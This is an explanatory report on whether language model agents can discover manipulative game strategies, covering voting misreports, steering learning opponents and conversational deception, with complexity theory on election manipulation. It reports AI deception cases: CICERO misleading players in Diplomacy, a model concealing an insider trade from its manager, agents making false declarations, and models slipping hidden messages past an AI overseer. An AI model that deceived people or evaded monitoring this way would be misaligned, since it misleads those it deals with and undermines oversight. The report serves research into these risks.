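# Whether language model agents can find manipulative strategies in games, and whether larger models are better at it

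## What manipulation in a game means and what it takes to find it

Game theory is the study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In many such situations, a participant can do better by misrepresenting what it wants, steering how an opponent learns, or telling other players misleading things. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers all study such behaviour and call it manipulation, though they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

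Some of the players are now language model agents. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI agent as such a model plus "scaffolding", meaning tools such as memory and a web browser, and the code that connects them. Scaffolding lets the system make plans and act on a goal that a user has set in ordinary language. In a game experiment, it can be very simple. A program describes the rules and the history of play in text, the model answers with a move or a message, and the program updates the game.

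Developers mostly test AI agents one at a time, although the agents will increasingly deal with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long Cooperative AI Foundation survey prompted by this concern, sorts the risks into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists conditions that make each more likely. One condition is private information. A used-car seller knows more about the car than the buyer does and gains by making it look better than it is, and an AI agent selling on someone's behalf has the same incentive. In a 2023 laboratory study, Shearer and co-authors showed that an agent trained only to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading other traders about market conditions. That agent was a reinforcement learner, not a language model. Hammond and colleagues call deception between AI agents under-explored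 and ask for tests of manipulation in settings with several agents. They also suggest that differences in model size and training data may make it easier for one model to deceive another. If they are right about size, people who can pay for a larger model will have an advantage when their agents negotiate with those of people who can't.

### Games, strategies and mechanisms

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each combination of actions is for each player. A strategy specifies what a player does in every situation the game can reach. A player's best response is the strategy that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

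The difficulty is predicting what the other players will do. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, someone who faces an ordinary decision can treat the uncertain part as a move of nature, like the weather. But a player in a game has to predict other people by working out how they reason, while they try to work out how she reasons.

A mechanism is a fixed rule, such as a voting rule or an auction, that turns participants' reports (rankings or bids) into an outcome.

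### Three kinds of manipulation

Misreporting to a mechanism is the easiest kind of manipulation to define precisely. Suppose ten people vote among Ana, Ben and Cleo. The candidate with the most votes wins, and alphabetical order breaks ties. Nine people have voted, four for Ana, four for Ben and one for Cleo. The tenth voter likes Cleo best, then Ben, then Ana. If she votes honestly for Cleo, Ana and Ben tie and Ana wins on alphabetical order. If she misreports her preference and votes for Ben, he wins, and she gets her second choice instead of her last.

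In symbols, let $f$ be the mechanism, $\theta_i$ participant $i$'s truthful report, $r_{-i}$ the reports of everybody else, and $u_i$ the value of an outcome to $i$ by her true preferences. A report $r_i' \neq \theta_i$ is a profitable misreport if

$$u_i\big(f(r_i', r_{-i})\big) > u_i\big(f(\theta_i, r_{-i})\big).$$

Economists call a mechanism strategyproof if no participant has a profitable misreport, whatever the others report. A majority vote between two options is the usual example. The definition of a profitable misreport treats the other reports as known. In a vote that isn't strategyproof, a voter who has only an opinion poll must average over the possible votes, so a misreport can improve the expected result for that voter but make the actual result worse.

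A player can steer a learning opponent through its moves alone, without making any report. For example, two players might repeat a game many times. One, the optimizer, plans ahead, while the other, the learner, adjusts to its past payoffs by a fixed rule. Each cell below lists the optimizer's payoff first.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
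| Optimizer plays Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up gives the optimizer one more point than Down whatever the learner does, so an optimizer that looks only one round ahead picks Up. The learner then finds that Left is the better reply, and the optimizer gets 2 points per round. If the optimizer plays Down instead, it gives up a point per round at first. But the learner gradually finds that Right scores higher against Down, and once it switches, the optimizer gets 3 points per round. Researchers call this opponent shaping, which means choosing moves to change what a learning co-player will learn to do.

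Most people would first think of manipulation in a game as misleading other players in conversation. CICERO, a system that Meta built in 2022, plays *Diplomacy*, a board game of conquest in which players negotiate alliances before they move. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) went through its game transcripts in *AI Deception*. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England support if anyone invaded the North Sea, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. CICERO had agreed to the invasion before it promised England support, so it didn't make the promise and later change its mind.

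In this report, a manipulation strategy is a way of playing that gains by any of these routes. Much good play uses none of them. A player who bids sensibly, keeps a useful alliance or anticipates an opponent's move shows strategic competence, which is general skill at choosing actions that serve one's goal when others are also choosing.

### Where the definitions disagree

In everyday speech, "manipulation" covers more than trickery. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists tactics such as nagging, guilt trips and threatening to withdraw a friendship, none of which has to leave the victim with a false belief. Writers on AI have tried to define the term more exactly, but their definitions differ.

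*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) offers four dimensions of manipulation instead of a single definition. A system has an incentive if influencing people raises its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of the influence, and harm is whether the influence leaves them worse off. An incentive alone doesn't show that a system will manipulate people, because a system with too little data or training may never act on it.

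It is hard to decide whether a definition of manipulation should require intent. If it doesn't, a system that tries actions at random and once happens to do something covert, harmful and rewarding counts as a manipulator. But there is no agreed way to measure intent. Park and colleagues avoid the problem by defining deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals of its own. They argue that what matters for risk is whether the pattern of behaviour would count as deceptive in a human.

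A definition of manipulation can include intent and still be applied by looking only at behaviour. Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli worked out how to do this for causal games, which are games drawn as diagrams of what influences what. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate the approach with a small example in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and a target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and otherwise nothing. The signaller earns 2 for escaping attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

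Suppose the target attacks only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller then earns 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends. Nine in ten defenders are strong, so the target does best by not attacking them. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so the weak signaller's bluff is part of a Nash equilibrium.

The definition of deception has three conditions, and the bluff meets them all:

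- The target has a false belief. It acts as it would have if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and it would have acted otherwise had it seen weakness.
- The signaller intentionally causes the target's decision. If peace were guaranteed in advance, a weak signaller would retreat and earn 3, so avoiding attack is its reason for defending.
- The signaller does not itself believe that it is strong. It defends whatever its type, so its behaviour does not depend on that proposition.

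The test for whether an agent intended an outcome is whether it would be content to do something else if that outcome were guaranteed. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) points out that this test excludes cases where an agent misleads by accident. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a similarly practical view of belief, on which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one helps to predict what it does.

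A bluff that the rules allow counts as manipulation under the causal-games definition, even though the target in the example knows exactly how the signaller plays and could not do better. Park and colleagues also count it, citing the poker program Pluribus, which bluffed human players into folding, and AlphaStar, which sent troops in one direction in the video game *StarCraft II* while it prepared an attack elsewhere. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), classes bluffs and feints the same way. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, which would include the bluff. But they also hold that a person who knows about an attempt to influence them and meaningfully assents to it is being persuaded, and someone who sits down at a poker table has arguably agreed to be bluffed. That seems a decent reason not to condemn the bluff, but a poor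 reason to leave it out of a study of what agents can find, because bluffing and breaking a promise call for much the same reasoning.

The other two kinds fit these definitions worse. The tenth voter deceives nobody, since a rule for counting ballots has no beliefs. Carroll and colleagues treat a closely related behaviour separately, as "strategic manipulation", in which people adapt to a system to get a better result from it. Steering is an even stranger case, because it involves neither a false belief nor obvious harm. When the optimizer keeps playing Down, the learner's expectation is accurate, and the learner earns 1 per round either way. The closest example in Carroll and colleagues' paper is a recommender system that optimises over a long horizon and gradually shifts a user's habits.

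Defining manipulation by payoffs covers all three kinds without requiring intent. Intent still matters when judging whether an agent has found a manipulative strategy, because it can make a profitable misreport by chance. In the election above, an agent that picks a name at random will do so one time in three. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the example of a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to say it did. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks like deceit but is chance. Shkolnikov proposes comparing falsehoods that benefit the system with falsehoods that don't. A model that denies trades it made, but does not confess to trades it never made, is responding to the advantage of lying.

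### Four steps to finding a strategy

To find a manipulation strategy, an agent has to notice the opportunity, compute the strategy, choose to use it, and carry it out. Experiments differ widely in which of these steps they leave to the agent.

Noticing is the step that a prompt can most easily make unnecessary. An agent told "you may misreport your preferences" already knows where to look. Shkolnikov makes a similar objection to Hagendorff's tests of deception in language models, where the prompt described what the other party knew and stated a goal that only a deceptive act could reach. Success in those tests shows that a model can work out the trick from the facts, but does not show that it would have thought to look for one.

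Computing a manipulative strategy ranges from trivial to infeasible. The tenth voter has only three ballots to compare. The search can be very large when there are many candidates, a complicated voting rule or an opponent whose learning rule is unknown, and theorists have proved that it is computationally hard for some mechanisms.

The ability to carry out a manipulative strategy matters a lot in a long game but little in a single vote. The optimizer in the table has to accept a worse payoff round after round before the learner switches actions. CICERO had to keep telling England one story and Germany another.

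An agent that completes all of these steps may still choose not to manipulate. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) offers evidence on this choice. In a June 2026 experiment, language model agents in a sustainability game declared their next action, and the researchers compared each declaration with what the agent then did. When the rules did not permit lying, 44% of declarations were false. When the rules permitted it, 65% were false, and most of the rise came from agents that named one target and attacked another, which increased from 17% to 34%. The researchers interpret this as permission amplifying an existing tendency. That may be right, but neither total measures only deliberate lying. A declaration can also turn out false because the agent changes its mind or loses track of its plan, and many of the false declarations were threats that the agent never carried out. Permission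 to lie also reminds agents that lying is possible, so the 21-point difference does not separate choosing to lie from noticing the option.

A low score alone does not show why an agent fell short. An agent that always tries to manipulate but computes the right strategy only one time in ten gets the same score as one that computes it correctly whenever it tries, but tries in only one game in ten. Anyone planning to deploy these agents would need to respond differently to each.

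### Capability and propensity

The standard terms for this difference are capability, which is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity, which is what it tends to do unasked. Noticing, computing and carrying out are mostly matters of capability, while choosing is mostly a matter of propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which will do worse at persuasion tasks than its skills suggest.

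They also propose a mathematical difference. In the usual model of test performance, the probability that a system of ability $\theta$ succeeds at a task of difficulty $b$ is

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $a$ sets how sharply success rises. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling:

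$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency and $A$ is a constant that scales the peak to 1. Success is likely only between the lower limit $b_l$ and the upper limit $b_u$. The experiments tested six families of language models on risk aversion and three other traits, and combining capabilities with propensities improved the predictions. Manipulation was not among the traits, but the same curve suits it well. The tenth voter loses an election by being too reluctant to misreport. Being too ready to misreport is also a problem, because under a strategyproof mechanism a false report can never help and may well hurt.

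Interest in measuring propensities is growing. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (October 2026) extends the approach to further traits and cites the European Union's code of practice for AI among the reasons. So far, there is stronger evidence that models can deceive than that they tend to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) finds good evidence that models deceive when instructed to, and some evidence that they do so spontaneously. Its main example of spontaneous deception is an experiment in which a model managing a stock portfolio under pressure to perform traded on an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. Shkolnikov objects that the prompt supplied the role and the pressure, and that the rate of insider trading varied substantially with the instructions. The same objection applies to games in general. Telling an agent to maximise its score already goes partway towards asking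 it to deceive, so a propensity measured in a game is always a propensity under those instructions.

### What "larger" can mean

People use "scale" for at least four things. In the proper sense, it means parameter count, which is the number of adjustable weights in the network, or training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to set them. Training compute depends on both the size of the network and the amount of training data. People also use "scale" loosely for reasoning length and model generation. Reasoning length is how much intermediate text a model produces before it answers, and it can vary while the weights stay the same. Model generation is a model's place in its developer's series of releases.

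Model size and capability used to rise together more than they do now. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of the past decade's gains came from larger training runs, while recent gains have come increasingly from further training after the initial run and from extra computation at the time of use. Developers also train small models on the outputs of large ones, a method called distillation, so a recent small model can gain skills from a much larger one. Outsiders know little about how companies build their most advanced models, which makes it hard to compare the newest systems on any common scale.

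When researchers stick to one measure of scale, the answer can be fairly precise. The same publication describes a 2025 study by Hackenburg and co-authors in which each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 1.8 percentage points more persuasion of human subjects. Hammond and colleagues report a result from Motwani and co-authors (2024) on a related skill, getting a hidden message past an AI overseer. GPT-2 showed no ability to do this, while Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 16% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and GPT-4 26%. These models, all long since overtaken, came from two developers over several years and differed in size, data and later training. The ranking therefore shows that more powerful models did better, but not whether size contributed. To isolate the effect of scale, an experimenter needs one family of models at several sizes, trained on the same data by the same recipe.

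## Theory: computing a dishonest vote that pays

Gibbard in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975 each proved that almost no usable voting rule is strategyproof. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers any rule that takes every voter's ranking of the candidates and always picks a single winner, provided at least three candidates can win. Any such rule is either a dictatorship, in which one voter's ranking decides the result whatever the others do, or it gives some voter a profitable misreport in some election.

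There are a few ways to remove the incentive to vote dishonestly, none of them very attractive. Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm discuss two in *How many candidates are needed to make elections hard to manipulate?* One is to let a randomly chosen voter decide, but this makes the result mostly random. The other is to assume that voters' preferences follow a particular pattern. For example, if the candidates lie along a line and everybody prefers candidates closer to their own favourite, a rule that elects the median favourite is strategyproof. But a designer can't be sure that real voters fit the assumption.

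The theorem guarantees only that a profitable misreport exists somewhere. It leaves open how often one exists and how hard it is to find.

How often voters can gain by misreporting their preferences depends a lot on how much they agree. Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, uses a simple model in which each voter holds one common ranking with probability $\theta$ and otherwise a random one. Plurality, where the candidate with the most first places wins, has a threshold at $\theta = (m-2)/(3m-2)$ with $m$ candidates, which is 0.2 for four candidates. In a large electorate, some group of voters could almost certainly gain by misreporting together if $\theta$ is below the threshold, and almost certainly no group could if it is above. The model also predicts well which rules are most vulnerable in two real datasets, from Netflix and FairVote.

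But those groups can be of any size, and a lone voter has far fewer opportunities. Durand cites a 2023 result by Xia that assumes all rankings are equally likely. Under many common rules, the chance that some group of at most $B$ voters out of $n$ can gain by misreporting is roughly proportional to $B/\sqrt{n}$, until it levels off. So a single voter can rarely gain this way in a national election, but may well be able to on a committee.

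### One election, six ballots

Under the Borda count with three candidates, each ballot gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last. Suppose that four voters have submitted the rankings b-a-c, b-a-c, a-b-c and c-b-a, and that ties go to a. So far a has 4 points, b has 6 and c has 2. The fifth voter truly prefers a to b and b to c, and she can submit six possible ballots:

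| Fifth ballot | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a-b-c (honest) | 6 | 7 | 2 | b |
| a-c-b | 6 | 6 | 3 | a |
| b-a-c | 5 | 8 | 2 | b |
| b-c-a | 4 | 8 | 3 | b |
| c-a-b | 5 | 6 | 4 | b |
| c-b-a | 4 | 7 | 4 | b |

Only the ballot a-c-b gets her favourite, a, elected. An honest ballot already gives a as many points as she can, so she has to take a point from b by ranking b last. A voter choosing at random among the five dishonest ballots would pick the right one a fifth of the time.

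Checking every ballot is easy here, but the number of possible rankings grows quickly with the number of candidates. Five candidates can be ranked in 120 ways, ten in about 3.6 million, and twenty in more than two billion billion. The question is whether a voter can find a dishonest ranking that helps them without checking them all.

### What "hard" means

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, $n$. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. For an input of size 60, an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps needs 3,600 steps, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs more than a billion billion. Theorists usually call a problem tractable if a polynomial-time algorithm solves it.

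The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an algorithm can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time, however long the proof takes to find. For example, a completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to produce. Deciding whether a voter can manipulate an election is usually in NP too, because anyone given a ballot can count the votes and see whether it works.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is NP-complete. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, theorists show how to translate a known NP-hard problem into it.

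Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and nobody has publicly proved that none exists. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported at the end of November that most computer scientists expect that none exists. They add that even a proof that one exists might not provide a method fast enough to use. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved an algebraic analogue of the expected answer. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this analogue as a long-recognised warm-up for P versus NP.

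NP-hardness is a worst-case property of a problem as its instances grow, so it doesn't apply to any single election. A problem can be NP-hard even if nearly all of its instances are easy.

### A greedy search and the rules that defeat it

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, asked whether this kind of hardness could protect elections that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem leaves exposed. They assumed that the manipulator knows every other ballot and wants to make a chosen candidate win. Their greedy algorithm builds the manipulator's ballot from the top down:

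1. Put the chosen candidate first.
2. Look for a remaining candidate who can take the next place without beating the chosen one.
3. If there is one, put that candidate there and go back to step 2. If there isn't, report that no ballot works.

In the Borda example, the algorithm puts a first, which brings a to 6 points. It can't put b second, because b would then have 7, so it puts c second, where c has only 3. b goes last with 6 points, and a wins the tie. With ten candidates, the algorithm makes at most 45 such checks, compared with 3.6 million possible ballots. A voter who wants the best result available can run it once for each candidate she prefers to the one who would win if she voted honestly.

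Bartholdi and colleagues proved that a method that never goes back on a choice always works if the voting rule meets two conditions. The candidate with the highest score must win, and a candidate's score must never fall when the set of candidates ranked below it on a ballot grows.

Suppose the algorithm gets stuck even though some winning ballot exists. Let $u$ be the unplaced candidate that the winning ballot ranks highest. If the algorithm put $u$ in the next place, only the other unplaced candidates would be below it. The winning ballot ranks at least those candidates below $u$, so $u$ would score no more than it does on the winning ballot. The chosen candidate is at the top of the algorithm's ballot, so it scores at least as much as on the winning ballot. It therefore still beats $u$, so the algorithm could have placed $u$, which contradicts the assumption that it was stuck.

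Plurality, Borda, maximin and Copeland's method all meet the conditions. Maximin scores each candidate by its worst result in a head-to-head contest, and Copeland's method scores each candidate by its head-to-head wins minus losses.

Bartholdi and colleagues found a rule that resists manipulation, called second-order Copeland. It breaks ties in the Copeland score by adding up the scores of the opponents each tied candidate has defeated, much as chess federations did at the time. Helping one candidate win a contest therefore also helps everyone who has beaten that candidate, so a voter can accidentally promote a rival.

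The proof that this rule is NP-hard to manipulate uses elections that encode logic puzzles. Many pairs of candidates are exactly tied head to head, and the manipulator's ballot decides each pair separately. Thirty pairs give more than a billion combinations. Each of several rivals is three points behind the chosen candidate on the tie-break and catches up only if three particular pairs are all decided in the way that helps it. The manipulator needs a ballot that keeps every rival from catching up, and finding one is a version of satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem.

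That proof is clever, but second-order Copeland isn't a very persuasive example. Conitzer and Sandholm point out in *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard* that all of the hardness comes from the tie-breaking rule.

Single transferable vote (STV) is a better voting rule to study because real elections use it, including those for the Irish presidency and the Australian House of Representatives. STV for a single seat is also known as instant-runoff voting. The candidate with the fewest first places drops out, that candidate's ballots pass to their next choices, and this repeats until a candidate has a majority.

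A small example shows why the greedy algorithm fails here. Suppose four voters rank a-b-c, three rank b-a-c and three rank c-b-a. If two candidates tie for last place, the alphabetically later one drops out. An eleventh voter wants candidate a to win. If she puts a first, b and c tie with three first places each, c drops out, and b beats a by 6 to 5. If she puts c first instead, b drops out and a beats c by 7 to 4. The greedy algorithm starts by putting a first, so it would wrongly report that she can't succeed.

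In 1991, Bartholdi and Orlin proved that manipulating STV is NP-hard even for a single voter, as long as the number of candidates can grow. Walsh (2011), in *Where Are the Hard Manipulation Problems?*, quotes their view that STV seemed to be the only voting scheme in actual use that resists manipulation in this way.

Designers can also deliberately make manipulation computationally hard. Conitzer and Sandholm add a round before the main vote that pairs off the candidates and eliminates the loser of each pair, which makes plurality, Borda and maximin NP-hard for a single voter to manipulate. Existing multi-stage elections can be similarly hard to manipulate. *The Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Primary Elections* (2026) proves that computing a best response in multi-stage primaries is NP-complete.

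### Few candidates and weighted votes

The hardness results for a single voter all assume that the number of candidates can grow, but most elections have only a few. Conitzer and Sandholm observe in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* that a voter who knows the other ballots can then try every possible ranking. With five candidates, she counts the votes 120 times, which is practical even under a complicated rule if one count is quick.

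Finding a dishonest vote isn't much harder for a coalition than for a single voter if all the members' votes weigh the same, because only the number of members casting each ballot matters. Ten voters can rank three candidates in about 60 million ways, but only 3,003 of these are distinct if we ignore who cast which ballot.

Weights change this, because it now matters who votes for what. Suppose a shareholder meeting chooses among a, b and p by the veto rule, under which each voter vetoes one candidate and the candidate with the lowest total veto weight wins. The other shareholders have cast vetoes with a total weight of 10 against p and none against a or b. A coalition with weights 7, 6, 4 and 3 wants p to win, and ties go to p. Its weights total 20, so it must put exactly 10 on each of a and b. It can, since 7 + 3 and 6 + 4 are both 10. If the weights were 8, 5, 4 and 3, the total would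 still be 20 but no split would work.

Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is an NP-complete problem called PARTITION. Conitzer and Sandholm translated it into weighted elections under several voting rules, and Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm then found how many candidates each rule needs before manipulation becomes hard to compute. The table below combines their results with those for single voters.

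| Rule | One voter, any number of candidates | Weighted coalition trying to elect a chosen candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | easy | easy |
| Veto | easy | NP-hard from 3 candidates |
| Borda | easy | NP-hard from 3 candidates |
| Copeland | easy | NP-hard from 4 candidates |
| Maximin | easy | NP-hard from 4 candidates |
| STV | NP-hard | NP-hard from 3 candidates |

Computing votes that stop a candidate is often much easier than computing votes that elect one. Under Borda, Copeland or maximin, a coalition only needs to try each alternative once, with every member ranking that alternative first and the unwanted candidate last. So the hardness of computing votes that elect a candidate gives little protection to someone a coalition only wants to keep out.

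These results all assume that the manipulators know how everyone else will vote. Conitzer and Sandholm show that uncertainty about the other votes can make the problem hard again, even for one manipulator whose vote has ordinary weight. A block of people who always vote alike acts like one voter with a heavier vote, so working out whether a candidate has any chance of winning can require solving the same problem that a coalition of weighted voters faces. But only computing the exact probabilities is shown to be hard. A program could simulate a few thousand plausible elections and choose the ballot with the best average result, which is probably good enough for most purposes.

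### How rare the hard cases are

Bartholdi and colleagues anticipated the main objection to their idea. They conceded that real elections might be small or structured enough to manipulate easily, and that good heuristics (shortcuts that usually work) might exist. They replied that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is also a worst-case result, so it has the same weakness as theirs. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't help someone who wants to run a secure election. As they acknowledged, a cryptographer wants a code that is dependably hard to break, and NP-hardness doesn't provide that.

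Walsh tested the worry by running searches on large numbers of generated elections. For STV, he drew the votes at random and measured the work needed to find a winning ballot or prove that there wasn't one. The published worst-case bound for the search grows as $1.62^m$ with $m$ candidates, which is over $10^{26}$ for 128 candidates. He observed growth closer to $1.008^m$. With 128 candidates and 128 other voters, an improved search took about three minutes on average on an ordinary desktop computer of the time.

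The problem was also easy with correlated votes and with ballots sampled from two real decisions. One was a ranking of 32 trajectories for a NASA spacecraft by ten teams of scientists, and the other was a hiring decision by a university committee. The two datasets are weak evidence about real elections, though, because each had only ten ballots, which Walsh resampled to make larger electorates.

He also looked for a phase transition, a sudden change in whether a problem has a solution as some quantity varies. In satisfiability, the probability of a solution drops sharply at a particular ratio of constraints to variables, and the hardest instances tend to cluster around the drop. If manipulation behaved the same way, the search would become very difficult at a critical coalition size.

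It didn't. For veto elections with three candidates, $n$ other voters and a weighted coalition of $k$, the probability that the coalition could elect its candidate fitted a smooth curve:

$$P \approx 1 - \tfrac{2}{3}e^{-k/\sqrt{n}}.$$

Without a coalition, the candidate has a one in three chance of winning. With 10,000 other voters and a coalition of 100, the chance that the coalition can make the candidate win is about 75%. Even with coalitions around that size, the program solved almost every case with hardly any search.

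Walsh's explanation is that a coalition rarely needs to split its weight perfectly. If it is too light to close the gap between the candidates, it cannot succeed. If it has more than enough weight to close the gap, almost any sensible division works. Only a narrow range in between is hard, and he estimates that the probability of an election falling in that range shrinks exponentially as the coalition grows. He presents this as a heuristic argument, not a proof.

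Walsh could deliberately produce hard cases with "hung" elections, in which all of the other voters veto the coalition's candidate and the coalition has exactly twice their weight, as in the shareholder example. The search then took a great deal of computation when the weights were large numbers. But adding a single voter with a random veto of similar weight made the problem easy again. Walsh's short overview of the experiments, *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (2010), reports that almost all of the many millions of elections were easy to manipulate or easy to prove safe.

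Theorists have reached similar conclusions by proof, and Walsh reviews their work. Xia and Conitzer showed that for a large class of rules, including STV, as the electorate grows, a coalition is either very unlikely to change the result or can very probably make any candidate win, and easily, except in a small range of coalition sizes. Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan showed that under any three-candidate rule that treats the candidates alike and is far from dictatorial, a randomly chosen misreport by at least one of the $n$ voters succeeds with probability at least proportional to $1/n$. Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel proved a similar result for four or more candidates. These probabilities are small in a large electorate, but they are far too big for manipulation to be hard in the way that breaking a code is hard.

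Defenders of complexity as a barrier can reply that many of the theorems assume voters' rankings are independent draws from the same distribution, whereas real voters follow parties and copy one another. Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that a simple greedy method usually succeeds, but their proof uses special "junta" distributions of votes, and Erdélyi and co-authors have questioned how much these reveal about ordinary elections. The hung elections also show that correlated votes can produce hard cases.

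I give more weight to the experiments than to these replies, because Walsh did test several kinds of correlation and the hard cases still needed an almost perfect balance. Anyone relying on hardness would have to show that real elections are often this balanced, and none of this work suggests that they are.

### When the voter is software

Conitzer, Lang and Sandholm were already worried about software voters in the early 2000s. Once an expert has written a manipulation algorithm, anyone can copy it, even into software that votes for people who know nothing about voting theory. Software also has more computing power than a human voter. And voting by software is likely to be more anonymous, which may make the voters less scrupulous.

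Unless P equals NP, no program can quickly find every profitable misreport under a voting rule that is NP-hard to manipulate. This limit applies to language models of any size. But a manipulator only needs a method that works in the election it is facing, and it can submit an honest ballot if the search fails. With five options and the other ballots known, a lone voter has only 120 possible rankings to check, however complicated the rule. A language model that can run code can leave the arithmetic to a program.

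Rules can still resist manipulation for reasons that have little to do with computation. STV is the best example. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) notes that in earlier studies, using both random and experimental data, STV and some of its variants consistently resisted coalitions better than other classical rules. In Durand's model, even a slight shared preference makes a large instant-runoff election almost certainly safe. Extra computing power doesn't help a manipulator in those elections because there is no profitable misreport to find.

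Secrecy is probably also a bigger obstacle to manipulation than hardness, since an agent that doesn't know the other ballots may choose a misreport that backfires. Bartholdi and colleagues deliberately gave the manipulator full information because they held that anyone protecting a voting rule should make the most conservative assumptions. For an agent voting in a small committee, full information removes most of the difficulty. If the agent still misses a misreport that would help it among six or 120 possible ballots, NP-hardness can't be the explanation.

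## Theory: computing how to steer an opponent that learns

Unlike a voter, who only has to find one good ballot, a player who wants to steer a learning opponent has to plan a sequence of moves, because each move affects what the opponent learns and therefore how it plays later. In the earlier example, the optimizer had to accept a lower payoff until the learner switched to Right.

Theorists usually study a game that two players, an optimizer and a learner, repeat for $T$ rounds. When the optimizer plays $a$ and the learner plays $b$, they earn $u_O(a,b)$ and $u_L(a,b)$ respectively. The optimizer knows both players' payoffs and the learner's rule, so it can predict how the learner will respond to any plan.

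### How the learner learns

The standard learning rule is multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge. Let $S_b(t)$ be the total that action $b$ would have earned the learner before round $t$, given the moves that the optimizer actually made. The learner then plays $b$ with probability

$$y_b(t) = \frac{e^{\eta S_b(t)}}{\sum_{b'} e^{\eta S_{b'}(t)}}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how strongly the learner favours actions with higher totals. In the earlier example, Right earns the learner one point more than Left whenever the optimizer plays Down. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and the optimizer plays Down from the start, the probability that the learner plays Right rises from 50% to 73% after ten rounds and 95% after thirty.

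*Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) notes that rules like this underlie superhuman poker programs and that researchers use them to model bidders in advertising auctions.

A learner's regret is the difference between what its best single action would have earned and what it actually earned:

$$\text{Regret} = \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_L(a_t, b) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_L(a_t, b_t).$$

A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than $T$, so its average regret per round goes to zero. With a well-chosen learning rate, multiplicative weights keeps regret to the order of $\sqrt{T \log n}$ for $n$ actions. No rule can improve on that order against an adversary who knows the rule and chooses the payoffs.

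An optimizer can exploit a gap in this guarantee. The guarantee evaluates the learner's actions against the moves the optimizer actually made, and doesn't account for how the optimizer would have responded if the learner had played differently.

Many no-regret rules, including multiplicative weights, are also mean-based. This means that if an action's total is more than $\gamma T$ behind another's, the learner plays it with probability at most $\gamma$, where $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. A mean-based learner gives old rounds as much weight as recent ones, so it is slow to respond when the optimizer changes its behaviour.

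### What an optimizer can secure

Suppose the optimizer could announce a mixed strategy $x$, meaning a probability for each of its actions, and the learner then played a best response. The most that the optimizer could earn per round is the Stackelberg value:

$$V = \max_x \; \max_{b \in \mathrm{BR}(x)} u_O(x, b),$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(x)$ is the set of the learner's best responses to $x$. If several responses are equally good for the learner, the definition assumes that it picks the one the optimizer prefers.

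In the earlier example, suppose the optimizer plays Down with probability $p$ and Up otherwise. The learner earns $1-p$ from Left and $p$ from Right, so Right is a best response once $p$ reaches one half. When the learner plays Right, the optimizer earns $4(1-p) + 3p = 4 - p$. It does best at $p = 1/2$, so $V$ is 3.5, compared with 3 for always playing Down.

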